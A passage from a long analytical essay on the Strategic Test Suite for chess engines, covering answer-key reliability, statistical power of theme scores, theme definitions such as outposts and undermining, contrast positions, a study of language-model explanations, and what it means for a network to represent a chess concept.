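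Zahavy and colleagues counted about 1,000 positions in the STS and treated them as multiple-choice puzzles. Player 0 did better than ordinary AlphaZero on most of the five sets and about as well on the rest. The whole team of ten did better still if a puzzle counted as solved whenever any player found the answer. The researchers point out that this method wouldn't work in a game, because it requires knowing the answer already, so they also tested rules that pick one player's move from the search statistics.

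Their search budget was very different from Mosca's. In the largest experiment, each player had 100 million simulated continuations per position, which would take about 20 minutes at 80 thousand positions per second. That is roughly 15,000 times the 0.08 seconds in jomega's run. With that much search, the solve rate is an even weaker measure of AlphaZero's evaluation than a score at a short limit would be.

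A network that plays without search makes the same move whether the time limit is a tenth of a second or 20 minutes, and its score depends only on what the network itself computes.

### How much one theme can show

Programmers often want to know about one theme, for example whether a change to the outpost bonus helped. Suppose an engine plays the top-scored move in 80 of the 100 outpost positions. If we treat those positions as a sample of all the outpost positions that might have gone into the suite, the standard error is

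√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 positions

A different set of 100 outpost positions, equally hard on average, could easily have given a score anywhere between 72 and 88. Running the engine again on the same 100 doesn't reduce this sampling error, because it would mostly repeat its moves. Partial credit reduces the error only slightly. The recapturing theme also has near-copies of the same position, so its effective sample size is below 100.

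If we treat two engines' results as independent samples, and each score has a standard error of 4 positions, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. By the usual 95 percent standard, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 11 positions, before we can say one engine is better. In the thread where Corbit vouched for the bishop-against-knight answers, the user El Gringo gave seven leading engines ten seconds per position on that theme. Rybka 3 solved 93, Zappa solved 85, Naum 4 and Stockfish 1.4 each solved 82, and the other three solved between 77 and 80. The theme therefore can't separate any two of the six engines below Rybka. Rybka's lead of 11 over Naum roughly meets the standard, but its lead of 8 over Zappa does not. Rybka was also used to choose the answers for at least some of the themes.

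The total score is much more precise. If an engine solves 80 percent of 1,500 positions, the standard error is about one percentage point, or about 46 rating points by Mosca's formula.

The engines faced the same positions, so treating them as independent samples wastes information. Nearly every engine solves the easiest positions and misses the hardest, so those positions don't show which engine is better. A paired comparison uses only the positions that one engine solved and the other missed.

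Suppose engine A solves 88 of the outpost positions and engine B solves 80. If these scores came from independent samples, a gap of 8 would be too small to show that A is better. But suppose both engines solved the same 78 positions, so that A alone solved 10 and B alone solved 2. If the engines were equally good, each of these 12 positions would be as likely to have been solved by A as by B. Twelve coin tosses split 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4 percent of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that A is better at these positions.

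The advantage disappears if the engines don't tend to solve the same positions. Suppose they had only 70 solved positions in common, about what chance would produce. Then A alone solved 18 and B alone solved 10, and a split that uneven happens by luck nearly 20 percent of the time. The total scores are still 88 and 80, so we can't tell from them which case we are in.

A paired comparison needs both engines' results on every position. Mosca's program can save a log of each run, but posted tables usually give only the totals for each theme. Anyone who compares all 15 themes also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If two engines are equally good and each theme has a 5 percent chance of showing a false difference, there is about a 54 percent chance that at least one theme will show one.

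## Whether the credited moves are the best moves

An STS score is only as reliable as its answer key, which nobody can prove correct. Complete tables of correct play exist only for positions with up to seven pieces, and one of the positions discussed below has 28. For positions like that, the key relies on engine analysis from around 2009, which confirmed moves that Natarajan had picked to fit the theme.

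That analysis was thorough for its time. Corbit estimated that each theme took about 1,000 processor hours, and a database procedure set the points by how good each alternative was relative to the best move. In 2022, in the thread that Rebel started, Corbit reckoned that hardware and software had each become 2¹⁰ times stronger since then, a combined factor of about a million. He gave no measurements, but modern engines are far stronger than the ones used to make the key. A modern engine that finds a better move than Rybka did earns fewer points than one that repeats Rybka's choice.

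An exact solution would also be coarser than the key. Every move leads to a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, so the solution would sort moves into at most three groups. The STS can give moves ten, six and four points only because engines give them different evaluations, which estimate each move's chances in practice. Two winning moves are equally good with perfect play, even if the key gives one twice as many points.

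### The 220 positions that Stockfish 14 missed

jomega changed STS-Rating so that it also counted the positions where the engine missed the top-scored move, then gave Stockfish 14 three seconds per position. It missed the top-scored move in 220 of the 1,500 positions, or 14.7 percent. In 67 of these it earned nothing, and in the other 153 it earned partial credit. Its total must therefore lie between 86 and 95 percent, compared with 84.7 percent in the run with about 0.08 seconds.

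A miss can mean that the engine made a mistake, that the key is wrong, or that the moves are so nearly equal that the choice between them means little. jomega went through some of the missed positions and found examples of each.

jomega, in *STS(v10.0) Simplification.018*, describes an engine error. After three seconds Stockfish moved its king to h1, which jomega considers clearly inferior, and it preferred other moves when it searched deeper. Even then it did not settle on the rook capture on e7 that jomega recommends, which leads to a queen exchange and leaves White a passed pawn ahead. It wanted to move a knight to f3 to give the White queen a way back. jomega would give that move eight points, and thinks most people would choose the capture because the resulting position is simpler.

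jomega, in *STS(v10.0) Simplification.002*, sides with Stockfish against the key, because the engine was right not to exchange knights.

In position 24 of the recapturing theme, White can retake a pawn on f4 with a knight at once or first put the other knight on d5. jomega explains that Black can't safely defend the f4 pawn, so White will soon take it anyway and reach the same position. Stockfish gives the two moves essentially the same evaluation. jomega suggests ten points for one and nine for the other, in either order.

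These examples don't show how the 220 misses divide among the three causes. The key could also contain more than 220 errors, because Stockfish may have agreed with some wrong answers.

### Square Vacancy 057: more time and fewer points

In position 57 of the square vacancy theme, material is equal. White's bishop on h4 pins the Black knight on f6, which can't move without exposing the queen on d8. The answer key gives 10 points for Qf4, which attacks the knight a second time, 3 for Re2, 2 for a4 and 1 for a3.

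According to jomega, Stockfish 14 played Qf4, worth ten points, in the original run, where it reached depth 15. Given three seconds, it reached depth 22 and played a4, a quiet pawn move worth two points. In a browser, at depth 24, it went back to Qf4.

At around depth 23, the evaluations of the four credited moves were within 0.4 pawns of each other, so a small change could alter the engine's choice. jomega then ran Stockfish to depth 47, where it evaluated Qf4 at 2.14 pawns and the other three moves at no more than 0.54. The answer key was right, and the engine's move at depth 22 was an error.

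jomega also explains why a strong human player would find Qf4 quickly. It seems to allow Black's pawn to advance to g5, where it attacks the queen and the bishop at once. White would answer by giving up the bishop for two pawns, with a dangerous attack on the Black king. A person can see this by following one line for about five half-moves.

The lower scores in the key are less reliable. jomega would cut Re2 to one point and raise a4 above two, but at depth 47 the two moves are only 0.02 pawns apart. Continuing the analysis from the end of each line gives some support for the change, because the evaluation rose to 3.69 in the a4 line and fell to zero in the Re2 line. But this tests only one line per move, and Black may have had a better reply earlier.

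### Square Vacancy 066: a better move than the listed one

In position 66 of the same theme, by contrast, the key gives ten points to queen to c6, but jomega found that Stockfish preferred bishop to f1 when given more time. The table shows the deeper evaluations for both positions and White's expected result, calculated with the Lichess formula.

| Position | Move | Points in the key | Deeper evaluation | Expected result |
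|---|---|---|---|---|
| 057 | Qf4 | 10 | +2.14 | 69% |
| 057 | Re2 | 3 | +0.52 | 55% |
| 057 | a4 | 2 | +0.54 | 55% |
| 057 | a3 | 1 | +0.43 | 54% |
| 066 | Qc6 | 10 | +4.2 | 82% |
| 066 | e4 | 6 | +4.3 | 83% |
| 066 | Bf1 | 5 | +6.1 | 90% |
| 066 | Qe2 | 4 | +5.4 | 88% |

In position 066, the two moves with the fewest points have the highest evaluations. An engine that searches deeply enough to choose Bf1 earns five points, while one that stops earlier and chooses Qc6 earns ten. The evaluations come from depths between 23 and 26, but that difference is unlikely to account for a lead of 1.9 pawns.

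jomega would change the scores to Bf1=10, Qe2=9, Qc6=8 and e4=8. Black has a bad bishop and weak pawns, and jomega thinks White wins with any of the four moves. If so, Qc6 isn't a mistake, and the fault in the key is that it gives the other three winning moves six points or fewer.

### The outpost move whose evaluation kept falling

Programmers questioned individual answers from the start. Corbit (2009), in *STS (v3.0)*, defended position 100 of the knight outpost theme, where Black's top-scored move puts a knight on d4. He ran Rybka 3 on the position for three hours. The evaluation for Black was +0.53 pawns at depth 2, fell to about zero by depth 8 and −0.16 by depth 14, and stayed near −0.42 from depth 21 to the end.

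Robert Hyatt thought this looked bad. Corbit replied that the positions were not tactical problems with a win to find, and that several would show small negative scores after long analysis. Hyatt answered that a steady fall in the score suggested deeper tactics. Natarajan said that he always took positions from the winning side, and that this was a rare exception in which the winner's evaluation had turned slightly negative. He was willing to replace it.

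Corbit was right that a falling score doesn't refute a move. If every other move is worse than −0.42, the knight move is still best. Hyatt was probably right about the tactics, because at depth 21 Rybka's expected line changed from quiet manoeuvres to a series of captures in which Black gives up a rook for a knight. Black's win is weak evidence for the move, since a player can win after a mediocre move if the opponent plays worse later.

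Rybka's output shows a more serious problem that neither of them raised. From depth 6 to depth 11 it alternated between Nd4 and moving the other knight to f4, and its scores for the two moves never differed by more than 0.04 pawns. Some other engines preferred one of the two possible knight moves to f4 after a long search, so Corbit revised the record to give each of those moves nine points, and Natarajan updated the file. Any of three knight moves now earns at least nine points, so the position hardly measures anything.

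### Re-scoring with current engines

The obvious remedy is to analyse the positions again, which takes little computer time. Mosca gave Stockfish 15 a minute per position on one processor core, which comes to 25 hours for the whole suite. Peter Martan, a user in Rebel's thread, thought this was too little. Even a much longer analysis would be practical, and it would correct cases like 066.

But a re-scored suite measures agreement with the engine that re-scored it, so a weaker engine can score higher than a stronger one. If the re-scoring engine finds the best move in 95 percent of positions, and a newer engine finds it in 97 percent but its mistakes are independent of the older engine's, the newer engine matches the key in about 92 percent of positions (0.95 × 0.97). An exact copy of the older engine matches it in all of them.

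There is a hint of this in a table Ferdy posted for the 1,035 positions he had re-analysed, a project he began with Stockfish 15. Stockfish 15 earned 92.7 percent of the points and the newer Stockfish 16.1 earned 91.8 percent, although 16.1 found two more top-scored moves. The difference in points is small enough to be chance.

Two strong engines score one position on Schröder's site quite differently. The site's record for it lists a bishop's capture on c5 as the best move but gives the ten points to the bishop's retreat to c3. Schröder, posting as Rebel, traced this inconsistency to an old file, STS-OLD.EPD, which he dates to 2008, so it may exist only in that copy. Neither of his two new keys has the inconsistency, but they differ from each other. The Stockfish key gives the capture ten points and the retreat four, while the Lc0 key gives the retreat ten and the capture nine. A rook move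 to g1 earns eight points with the Lc0 key and none with the Stockfish key. Martan asked whether one of the two must be more correct. Schröder replied that he wanted people to choose the engine they trusted most, and that he preferred Lc0.

The choice of answer key hardly matters for ranking engines, since Schröder's six engines came out in the same order with both keys. It does matter when someone uses a single position as evidence, for example that a network misses an outpost. The credited move should then be best in both keys, or the researcher should at least say whose key they used.

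Re-scoring also makes the original positions less important. Schröder made a similar test from the games of Alekhine, a former world champion, and said in Rebel's thread that the STS positions didn't seem necessary.

### Points based on the loss of expected result

Re-scoring does not determine how many points each move should get. In Rebel's thread, Schröder says he gives the best move ten points and deducts one point from every other move for each 0.05 pawns by which it trails, so a move that trails by 0.20 pawns earns six. He leaves out moves that trail by more than 0.50 pawns.

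This works for level positions but not for winning ones. In Square Vacancy 066, Qe2 would earn nothing because it trails Bf1 by 0.7 pawns, although White is winning easily after either move. The scorer could instead base the points on expected result, using the percentages in the table. If a move lost one point for each percentage point it gave up, Qe2 would earn 7.5 points and Qc6 two, while the three weaker moves in 057 would earn nothing.

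Someone would still have to choose the rate. jomega's proposed scores for 066 imply a gentler one, very roughly four percentage points per point. The expected result also depends on who plays the rest of the game. Between two strong engines, the side with a 4.2-pawn advantage would almost always win, so 82 percent is too low and the four moves are nearly equal. The evaluations also still come from an engine, so the circularity remains.

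Crediting more moves can also narrow the score gap between strong and weak engines. On Schröder's Stockfish key, the engine Berserk 9 scored 18 percentage points more than Toga 4, a much weaker engine. On a key that Mosca made from Stockfish 15's ten best moves in each position, the gap was 12.5 points. Mosca later switched to a maximum of 100 points per position because a ten-point scale has trouble separating engines of similar strength.

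### Dropping near-ties

The user jdart argued for dropping positions where the best moves are nearly equal in a 2009 thread about Corbit's bishop-against-knight positions. A good engine weighs more than a hundred positional factors, so if two moves are close, a small change to a few weights can change its choice without making it play worse. Corbit agreed that better scores on the suite might not mean better play.

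Re-scoring has revealed positions with more than one best move. In Rebel's thread, Norm Pollock listed a position where four moves now earn ten points each. Martan kept only about 590 of the 1,500 positions for his own tests, partly because many had more than one good answer and partly because modern engines solved the others too easily.

For an engine that solves 80 percent of the positions, this cut raises the standard error of the total from about 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Each theme would have about 40 positions on average, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so two engines treated as independent samples would have to differ by about 18 points for the difference to be meaningful. The cut also removes easy positions that are useful for testing weak engines. Matovic pointed out that these positions still help amateur programmers, whose engines are rated anywhere from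 1000 to above 3000.

The cut also strengthens the bias that the 0.20 rule introduced. In Rebel's thread, Mosca says a good test position has widely spread evaluations for its ten best moves, for example from +3.00 down to −0.50. Such a position has a reliable answer, but selecting for this spread would remove quiet positions, in which several sensible plans are worth about the same, from the suite.

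## What a theme label means

In position 71 of the knight outpost theme, White has a knight on c3 and pawns on c4 and e4. Black has pushed the c-pawn to c5 and the e-pawn to e5, so neither can ever attack d5. The answer key gives ten points for moving the knight to d5. Someone who files this position under "knight outposts" may mean that the board contains an outpost, that the credited move occupies it, or that the move is best because of the outpost. The last claim is the strongest. If it is true, some other move should be best when the outpost is removed.

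For the other two claims, the STS relies on Natarajan and Corbit's judgment. The engines that confirmed the moves gave evaluations without reasons, and neither author describes changing a position to see whether the same move was still best without the theme.

In *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)*, Hyatt described a position where the reason for an engine's choice is easier to see. After 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 and almost any reply, White can push a pawn to d4. The push fights for the centre but wins nothing, and White has other playable moves. An engine that chooses d4 probably does so because its evaluation favours the centre. But the 0.20 rule would probably exclude the position, because the other moves are nearly as good.

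### Where the words come from

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) traces the vocabulary back to players who wrote for other players. In 1889 Steinitz argued that analysis should rest on general ideas and on "reasoning by analogies of positions", so that a lesson from one position could guide judgment in similar ones. By 1929 Aron Nimzowitsch had given players terms for many of these ideas, including blockade, outposts, overprotection and prophylaxis.

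These writers explained how a strong player should understand a position, but a player who knows what an outpost is still has to decide whether to occupy it now, later or never. Ciancarini and Pareschi credit Kotov's *Think Like a Grandmaster* (1971) with taking up that problem by having the player list candidate moves and analyse each in turn.

They also sort 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 by which of nine stages of strategic reasoning the studies examined: keeping track of the board, recognising features, generating candidate moves, calculating, planning, weighing trade-offs, choosing a move, explaining the choice, and judging one's own reasoning. A study can count under several stages. Of the 84, 63 examined choosing a move, 43 recognising features, 17 planning and only nine explaining the choice. No second person independently classified all the studies, so the exact counts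 depend on the pair's judgment, but the gap between 63 and 17 is large.

They sort the evidence under ten headings, including move quality, playing strength, strategic understanding and whether a stated explanation matches the actual decision process. They warn that a good move alone is not evidence of planning. By the same reasoning, a high outpost score does not prove that an engine recognises outposts.

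### Themes with a rule and themes without one

A short program can find outposts. For a White knight, a square is an outpost if

- a White pawn protects it, and
- no Black pawn on a neighbouring file stands on a higher rank.

For d5, the second condition means that Black has no pawn on c6, c7, e6 or e7. A pawn on any of those squares either already attacks d5 or could do so by advancing. Anyone who applies the rule will get the same answer, although it does not account for pawns that change files by capturing, and players could argue about whether a pawn must protect the square.

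White's top-scored move is a knight to d5 in seven of the 100 positions. In five of them (15, 66, 71, 76 and 83), a pawn protects the knight and no Black pawn can attack it. In position 85 no Black pawn can attack the knight, but a rook protects it instead of a pawn. In position 31 a Black pawn on c6 already attacks d5, and the move works tactically. If the pawn takes the knight, the c-file opens and White's queen takes Black's queen on c7. A Black bishop recaptures, and White's rook takes the bishop, which recovers the piece and leaves the rook on the seventh rank.

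Natarajan and Corbit released the theme as "Knight Outposts/Centralization/Repositioning", and the announcement lists three kinds of answer: a knight goes to the centre, steps back to find a better route, or takes control of weak squares in the opponent's position. All 100 top-scored moves are knight moves, and 14 of them take the knight back to its own side's first two ranks. In position 65, for example, a White knight retreats from c3 to d1. Mosca's list shortens the name to "Knight Outposts", so a researcher who trains a probe on that label would be training it on all three kinds of move.

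The rule also doesn't determine when a player should occupy an outpost. In position 13, a White knight on c3 can reach two squares that meet both conditions, b5 and d5. The key gives ten points for b5 and none for d5. In position 93, a White knight can go to d5, which is an outpost, or to f5, which isn't one by the rule because Black still has a pawn on g7. The key gives ten points for f5 and none for d5. Hyatt's engine Crafty solved 96 of the 100 positions with a limit of ten seconds per position, and it missed both of these by playing the knight to d5. With 30 seconds, it solved position 93.

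Undermining has no comparable rule. In the thread that swami started about the first theme, Allard Siemelink, who wrote the engine Bright, asked what the concept was. Corbit answered that it means attacking a piece, usually a pawn, that defends another. He added a formal definition of "removal of the guard", a tactic in which a player captures the defender or forces it to move. This confused Siemelink, who had thought the suite was strategic, and Corbit replied that undermining could be strategic or tactical depending on the position. A programmer could write a rule for "attacks a defender", but most pawns defend something, so the rule would cover a large share of all moves that attack a pawn, and it is hard to specify which of those attacks matter.

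Bright's results show what can happen when nobody has defined the concept precisely. Corbit had noticed that Bright scored badly on undermining and expected it to gain a lot of strength if Siemelink programmed the idea. Siemelink replied that a newer version already solved 93 of the 100 positions, and that the main difference was better king safety, including how it evaluated pawns shielding a king or advancing against it. Natarajan had told him that the theme wasn't about king safety. Bright may have improved because its new evaluation favoured pawn advances, though nobody tested this. With an evaluation that counted only material, Bright solved about 30 positions at two seconds each, compared with 77 for the full evaluation.

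"Avoiding pointless exchanges" is harder still to define. A program can easily detect an exchange, but an exchange is pointless only if it gains nothing compared with the other moves. Whoever applies the label must already know that the exchange isn't the best move, whereas they can check the board for an outpost before looking for the best move.

### Scoring without knowing the theme

A player could exploit the kinds of moves that each theme rewards. Nearly all the answers in the undermining theme are pawn moves, as swami noted. In the third position White has only two legal pawn moves, a3 and the key move c5, so a player who picks a pawn move at random has an even chance of earning ten points.

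The same kind of shortcut works for outposts. In position 71 White has 40 legal moves, and the credited ones are worth 15 points in total, so a random move earns 0.375 points on average. Five of the 40 are knight moves, and one of those is worth ten points. A player who knows only to move a knight, and picks one at random, therefore earns two points on average, more than five times as many.

For the centre control theme, Swaminathan ruled out pawn moves and asked for moves that put a queen, rook, bishop or knight on a central square. That rule would narrow the 40 moves in position 71 to two, knight to d5 and bishop to d4. For the king activity theme, swami (2010) collected king moves in *STS (v11.0)* and rejected castling and replies to check. A player who always moves the king therefore has at most eight moves to choose from.

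Engines don't see the name of the theme, so they can't choose a different shortcut for each theme. But an engine whose evaluation gives a general bonus for advancing pawns could do well on the undermining positions without having anything like the idea of undermining.

Programmers argued about a similar problem with the Swiss Test, a suite that asks an engine to avoid a bad move. Uri Blass called it a joke because programs can often avoid the move for the wrong reason. Boak (2002), in *Swiss Test*, replied that a weaker engine is unlikely to do this in an abnormally large number of positions. Boak is right if the wrong reasons are unrelated, because luck should then roughly even out. But in a themed suite, one habit can repeatedly give the right answer for the wrong reason.

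### Where themes overlap

A position has only one label in the STS, even if it fits several themes. In the outpost theme, 49 of the 100 top-scored moves put a knight on d4, e4, d5 or e5, and those moves also match the description of centre control. The 1,400 positions in the other themes surely include some with outposts, so a researcher can't assume that a position with a different label has no outpost.

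The three themes about exchanges are especially hard to separate. swami (2010), in *STS [v10.0]*, defines simplification as exchanging pieces of equal value. A defender might do this to weaken an attack, and a player who is ahead might do it to reduce the opponent's chances. The Strategic Test Suite site adds that the theme tests knowledge of good trades and the ability to tell good pieces from bad ones. A player with those skills should also know which exchanges to avoid, the subject of theme 15.

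Theme 7 covers offers to simplify. *STS (v7.0)* (swami, 2009) describes moves that place a piece where the opponent can trade it, especially when the player making the offer is ahead. The opponent should sometimes decline. Records in themes 7 and 10 both use the name "Simplification", so "Simplification.018" refers to two different positions. In theme 7, it is a position where the top-scored move is a bishop move to e4. In theme 10, it is the position where jomega recommended a rook capture on e7. Only the version number distinguishes them, so sorting the records by name alone merges 200 positions into one theme.

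Position 2 of theme 10 may belong in theme 15. Black can simplify by exchanging knights on f3, but jomega considers this the wrong move because White recaptures with the g-pawn, which then protects the weak pawn on e4. Stockfish put Black about 0.4 pawns ahead in that line, compared with 1.4 if Black instead protected the e5 pawn with a rook and kept the knights on. jomega would give the rook move ten points and leaves the exchange out of the revised key.

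If the themes largely test one general skill, that would help explain why STS scores track playing strength. In *Need STS data*, swami wanted each theme to measure knowledge of that theme and was surprised by the link between scores and strength.

### Contrast positions

The main gap in the STS is that every position in a theme rewards the theme's move, so a player who always makes that move is never penalised for it. Positions 13 and 93 test where the knight should go, but no position in the outpost theme tests whether the knight should move at all.

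A contrast position is close to a themed one, but the theme is absent or its usual move is wrong. Suppose White has a knight on c3 and a pawn on e4, and Black has pawns on a7, b7, d6 and e5 and no c-pawn. The square d5 is an outpost, and Nd5 is best. Now suppose the a7 pawn is on c7 instead, and some other move is best. Black can attack a knight on d5 with c7–c6, forcing it to retreat or allow an exchange, so d5 is no longer an outpost.

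This pair separates a player who always occupies d5 from one who checks the outpost rule first. Always going to d5 earns ten points in the first position and none in the second, while checking the rule can earn ten in both.

But the pair doesn't show whether a player knows when the outpost matters. To test that, the tester also needs a position with an outpost where Nd5 is wrong, and one without an outpost where Nd5 is right. In the first, the pawn could be on a7 while Black threatens a checkmate that Nd5 doesn't stop. In the second, the pawn could be on c7, but a knight on d5 would attack a queen and a rook at once. The table assumes that each answer key credits one move and that a player who doesn't play Nd5 finds the right alternative whenever there is one.

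| Black pawn and situation | Outpost on d5? | Is Nd5 right? | Always occupies d5 | Occupies d5 only if it is an outpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a7, quiet position | yes | yes | 10 | 10 |
| a7, Black threatens checkmate | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| c7, the knight attacks queen and rook | no | yes | 10 | 0 |
| c7, quiet position | no | no | 0 | 10 |

If a suite had 100 positions like the one in the first row, both players would score 1,000 points. With 25 positions from each row, both would score 500, so the total still wouldn't distinguish them. The tester has to report the score for each row separately. A player who knows when the outpost matters should do well in all four rows.

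A contrast position can change more than the outpost. Moving the pawn from a7 to c7 also opens the a-file for Black's rook and protects the pawn on d6, so Black's best plan might change for those reasons instead. And c7–c6 may not refute Nd5 if White is willing to exchange knights. The tester should confirm the best move in both positions with a strong engine, and use many pairs that remove the outpost in different ways. They could then identify an engine that stops playing Nd5 only when the a-file opens.

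The other STS themes provide some contrast by accident, because an engine that always occupied outposts would lose points there whenever an outpost was available but another move was best. Its total would fall, but its outpost score would stay high. Nobody appears to have marked which positions in the other themes have outposts, so a programmer can't identify this habit from the theme scores.

Tests with unfamiliar or changed positions are more common in research on language models than in research on classical engines. In Ciancarini and Pareschi's count, 13 of 28 groups of language-model studies tested generalisation, memorisation or robustness, compared with six of 37 groups of classical-engine studies.

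### Testing explanations on nearby positions

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (October 2026) use a similar contrast to test explanations. They ask language models to explain why Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another. Each explanation has to name a motif, a small program that returns true or false for any board, such as one that checks whether Black has a pawn on d6.

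The researchers took 100 positions from master-level games in which the best move is at least 0.75 pawns better than a weaker alternative. Stockfish then played out several continuations, producing three kinds of quiet position. Positive positions follow the best move and keep its advantage, while negative positions follow the weaker move. A nearby negative starts out like a positive position, but the player who is ahead later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

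The model sees four positive and four negative positions. Press and Golubev then test its motif on eight unseen positions of each of the three kinds and take the lowest of the three accuracies as the score. In one case, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positive positions from the negative ones. But it got a low score because the pawn was still on d6 in a nearby negative, where the advantage was gone.

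Taking the lowest accuracy makes the test strict. A motif that is true on every board gets all the positives right and all the negatives wrong, so it scores zero. A motif that is true on the positives and nearby negatives but false on the ordinary negatives has an average accuracy of 67 percent, but it also scores zero.

When Press and Golubev simply asked for explanations, the eight language models averaged between 0.031 and 0.173. Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, had the lowest average. One of its motifs checked for a White queen on d1 and a Black queen on a5. Press and Golubev then had each model propose 100 motifs one after another. Their method, BinProp, kept motifs that were true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and didn't largely repeat an earlier motif. For each test position, it chose up to three motifs that fitted the examples. This raised every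 model's average, to between 0.174 and 0.296, and Fable 5 went from last to first.

Those are large gains, but the scores are still low. A program that answered true or false at random on every board would average about 0.35, because each accuracy would be near one half and the score is the lowest of three. Real motifs can score lower, probably because the positions in a group resemble each other, so a motif that is wrong about one is often wrong about most of the others.

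Simple versions of familiar themes didn't do especially well. Qwen3.5's run, which had the lowest BinProp score, began with motifs such as a knight in the centre and a rook on an open file. Press and Golubev also tested an earlier method that writes commentary using concepts detected inside Leela Chess Zero, and it scored 0.051. In a game between Karpov and Ermenkov, it explained a knight move to e4 only by the knight being in the centre. BinProp's explanation combined material balance, king safety and attacking pressure, and scored much higher. A knight in the centre is easy to detect, but players have one in many positions where they aren't better.

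There is some evidence that the scores match human judgment. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8 percent of 232 choices. The 95 percent interval runs from 49.8 to 71.5 percent, so the preference could be due to chance, and two players who saw the same pair agreed only 63 percent of the time. A second check supported the scores more strongly. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators with higher-scoring motifs agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66).

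The test measures whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones. Press and Golubev point out that it doesn't show that the engine uses the idea. They tested motifs that language models wrote, not the STS themes. The outpost rule could go through the same test because it already returns true or false for any board. For undermining, someone would first have to write down a rule that other players accept.

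## From the right move to a represented theme

When programmers say that an engine "knows about outposts", they usually mean that it scores well on outpost positions. Researchers who study neural networks say that a network "represents" the theme. They use that word in at least three senses, and a high score is much stronger evidence of representation in some senses than in others.

### Three senses of "represent"

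In the weakest sense, someone can read the theme from the network's activations. A probe that receives the activations for a position can tell whether White has an outpost on d5. This demands very little, because the pawns settle the matter and the network receives the whole board as input. Write x for the board, h for the activations in some later layer, and Z for the label "outpost" or "no outpost". If half the positions have an outpost, the label has an uncertainty H(Z) of 1 bit, and the board removes all of it:

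I(Z; x) = H(Z) − H(Z | x) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The network computes h from x, so h can't carry more than that 1 bit. At most, the network can rearrange the information already on the board so that a simple probe finds it easily.

In the second sense, the network also uses the information to choose moves. A network could have the information without using it this way. For example, it could work out which squares are safe from pawns to estimate the result of the game, while its choice of move depended on other things. Altering the activations that represent those squares would then leave its moves unchanged.

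In the third sense, the network uses the information as information about the theme. The same internal state occurs whether the outpost is on d5 or f5, in a crowded middlegame or an ending, and each time it makes the knight move more likely. When the state occurs and there is no outpost, the network plays as if there were one, and the move is wrong for that reason.

These senses roughly follow the criteria that Harding (2023) proposed for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She applies them to grammatical properties, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criteria information, use and misrepresentation. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations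 to represent the property incorrectly.

A state that represents a theme must be able to misrepresent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why this is a problem using the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of carrying information. In Dretske's sense, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a state that represented outposts just by carrying information could never be wrong about one. Dretske responded by appealing to function. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees still has the function of showing the temperature, so it misrepresents the temperature on a frosty day. Training plausibly gives a network's states their functions, since it keeps states that help to predict good moves.

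In chess, the requirement can help explain a network's errors. Suppose a network puts a knight on d5 although Black can drive it away by playing a pawn from c7 to c6. If a state representing outposts was activated by mistake, the error should appear mainly in positions that look like outposts, for example where the c-pawn is still on its starting square. If the network just gives central knights a high value, the error should appear almost regardless of where the pawn stands.

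Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. It also objects that Harding ties her criteria to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. Under her criteria, a chess network could represent outposts when it chooses a move but not when it evaluates the position. Even if both objections are right, errors can still be evidence, because they help to distinguish a theme from closely related features.

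A story Robert Hyatt tells in *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)* helps show how demanding the third sense is. In 1993 or 1994, Larry Kaufman tried a set of rating positions on Cray Blitz, Hyatt's supercomputer program, and it found nearly every answer in under a second. In one position, each side had a pawn racing to promote, and both needed the same number of moves. Simpler programs scored this as a draw. Cray Blitz's evaluation accounted for one pawn promoting with check, which left the other side no time to promote.

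Kaufman then changed the position to look for a case that Cray Blitz would get wrong. He moved the enemy king close to the promotion square, where the check no longer helps. He added a pair of pawns, and then set up a race in which the new queen checks the king and wins the other new queen behind it. Cray Blitz got all of these right. Hyatt admitted that it must get some cases wrong, but said that Kaufman hadn't found one yet.

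### The argument from a high score

Anyone who goes from a high outpost score to the claim that a network represents outposts needs something like these four premises:

1. The network plays the credited moves in the theme's positions well above a baseline.
2. Those moves are right because of the theme.
3. No other process open to the network would find them as often.
4. Choices that depend on the theme need an internal state that carries it.

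Together they show a represented theme in the second sense, a state that carries information about the theme and affects the moves. They don't show one in the third sense, because every position comes from the same suite and the theme's usual move is never a bad one.

The premise about the baseline is the easiest to check. With the same time per position, Siemelink's engine Bright solved about 47 more undermining positions with its full evaluation than when it counted only material. That gap is far too large to come from sampling error or a few mistakes in the answer key.

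The premise that the moves are right because of the theme is weaker, partly because the themes are broad. *Strategic Test Suite (STS) v1.0 is available for testing* labels the first 100 positions "Undermining/Pawn Weakening". A pawn push can leave the opponent with weak pawns without attacking a defender, so an engine that understands weak pawns could score points for undermining. The outpost theme has a similar problem because some of its answers are knight retreats that don't occupy an outpost.

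### Other ways to find the move

Most of the trouble lies in the claim that no other process would do as well. There are at least four rivals.

An engine can find a move that fits a theme just by calculating that it wins material. In a thread that swami started, Eelco de Groot reported on his engine Blueberry, which he had limited to a depth of about eight half-moves. In position 8 of the undermining theme, White pushes a pawn to g6, where it attacks two of the pawns that shelter Black's king. Blueberry preferred other moves for 26 seconds, the last a rook move it evaluated at +1.07. It then found a line of captures after the push and raised its evaluation to +2.61. That line leaves White about two pawns ahead by the usual piece values.

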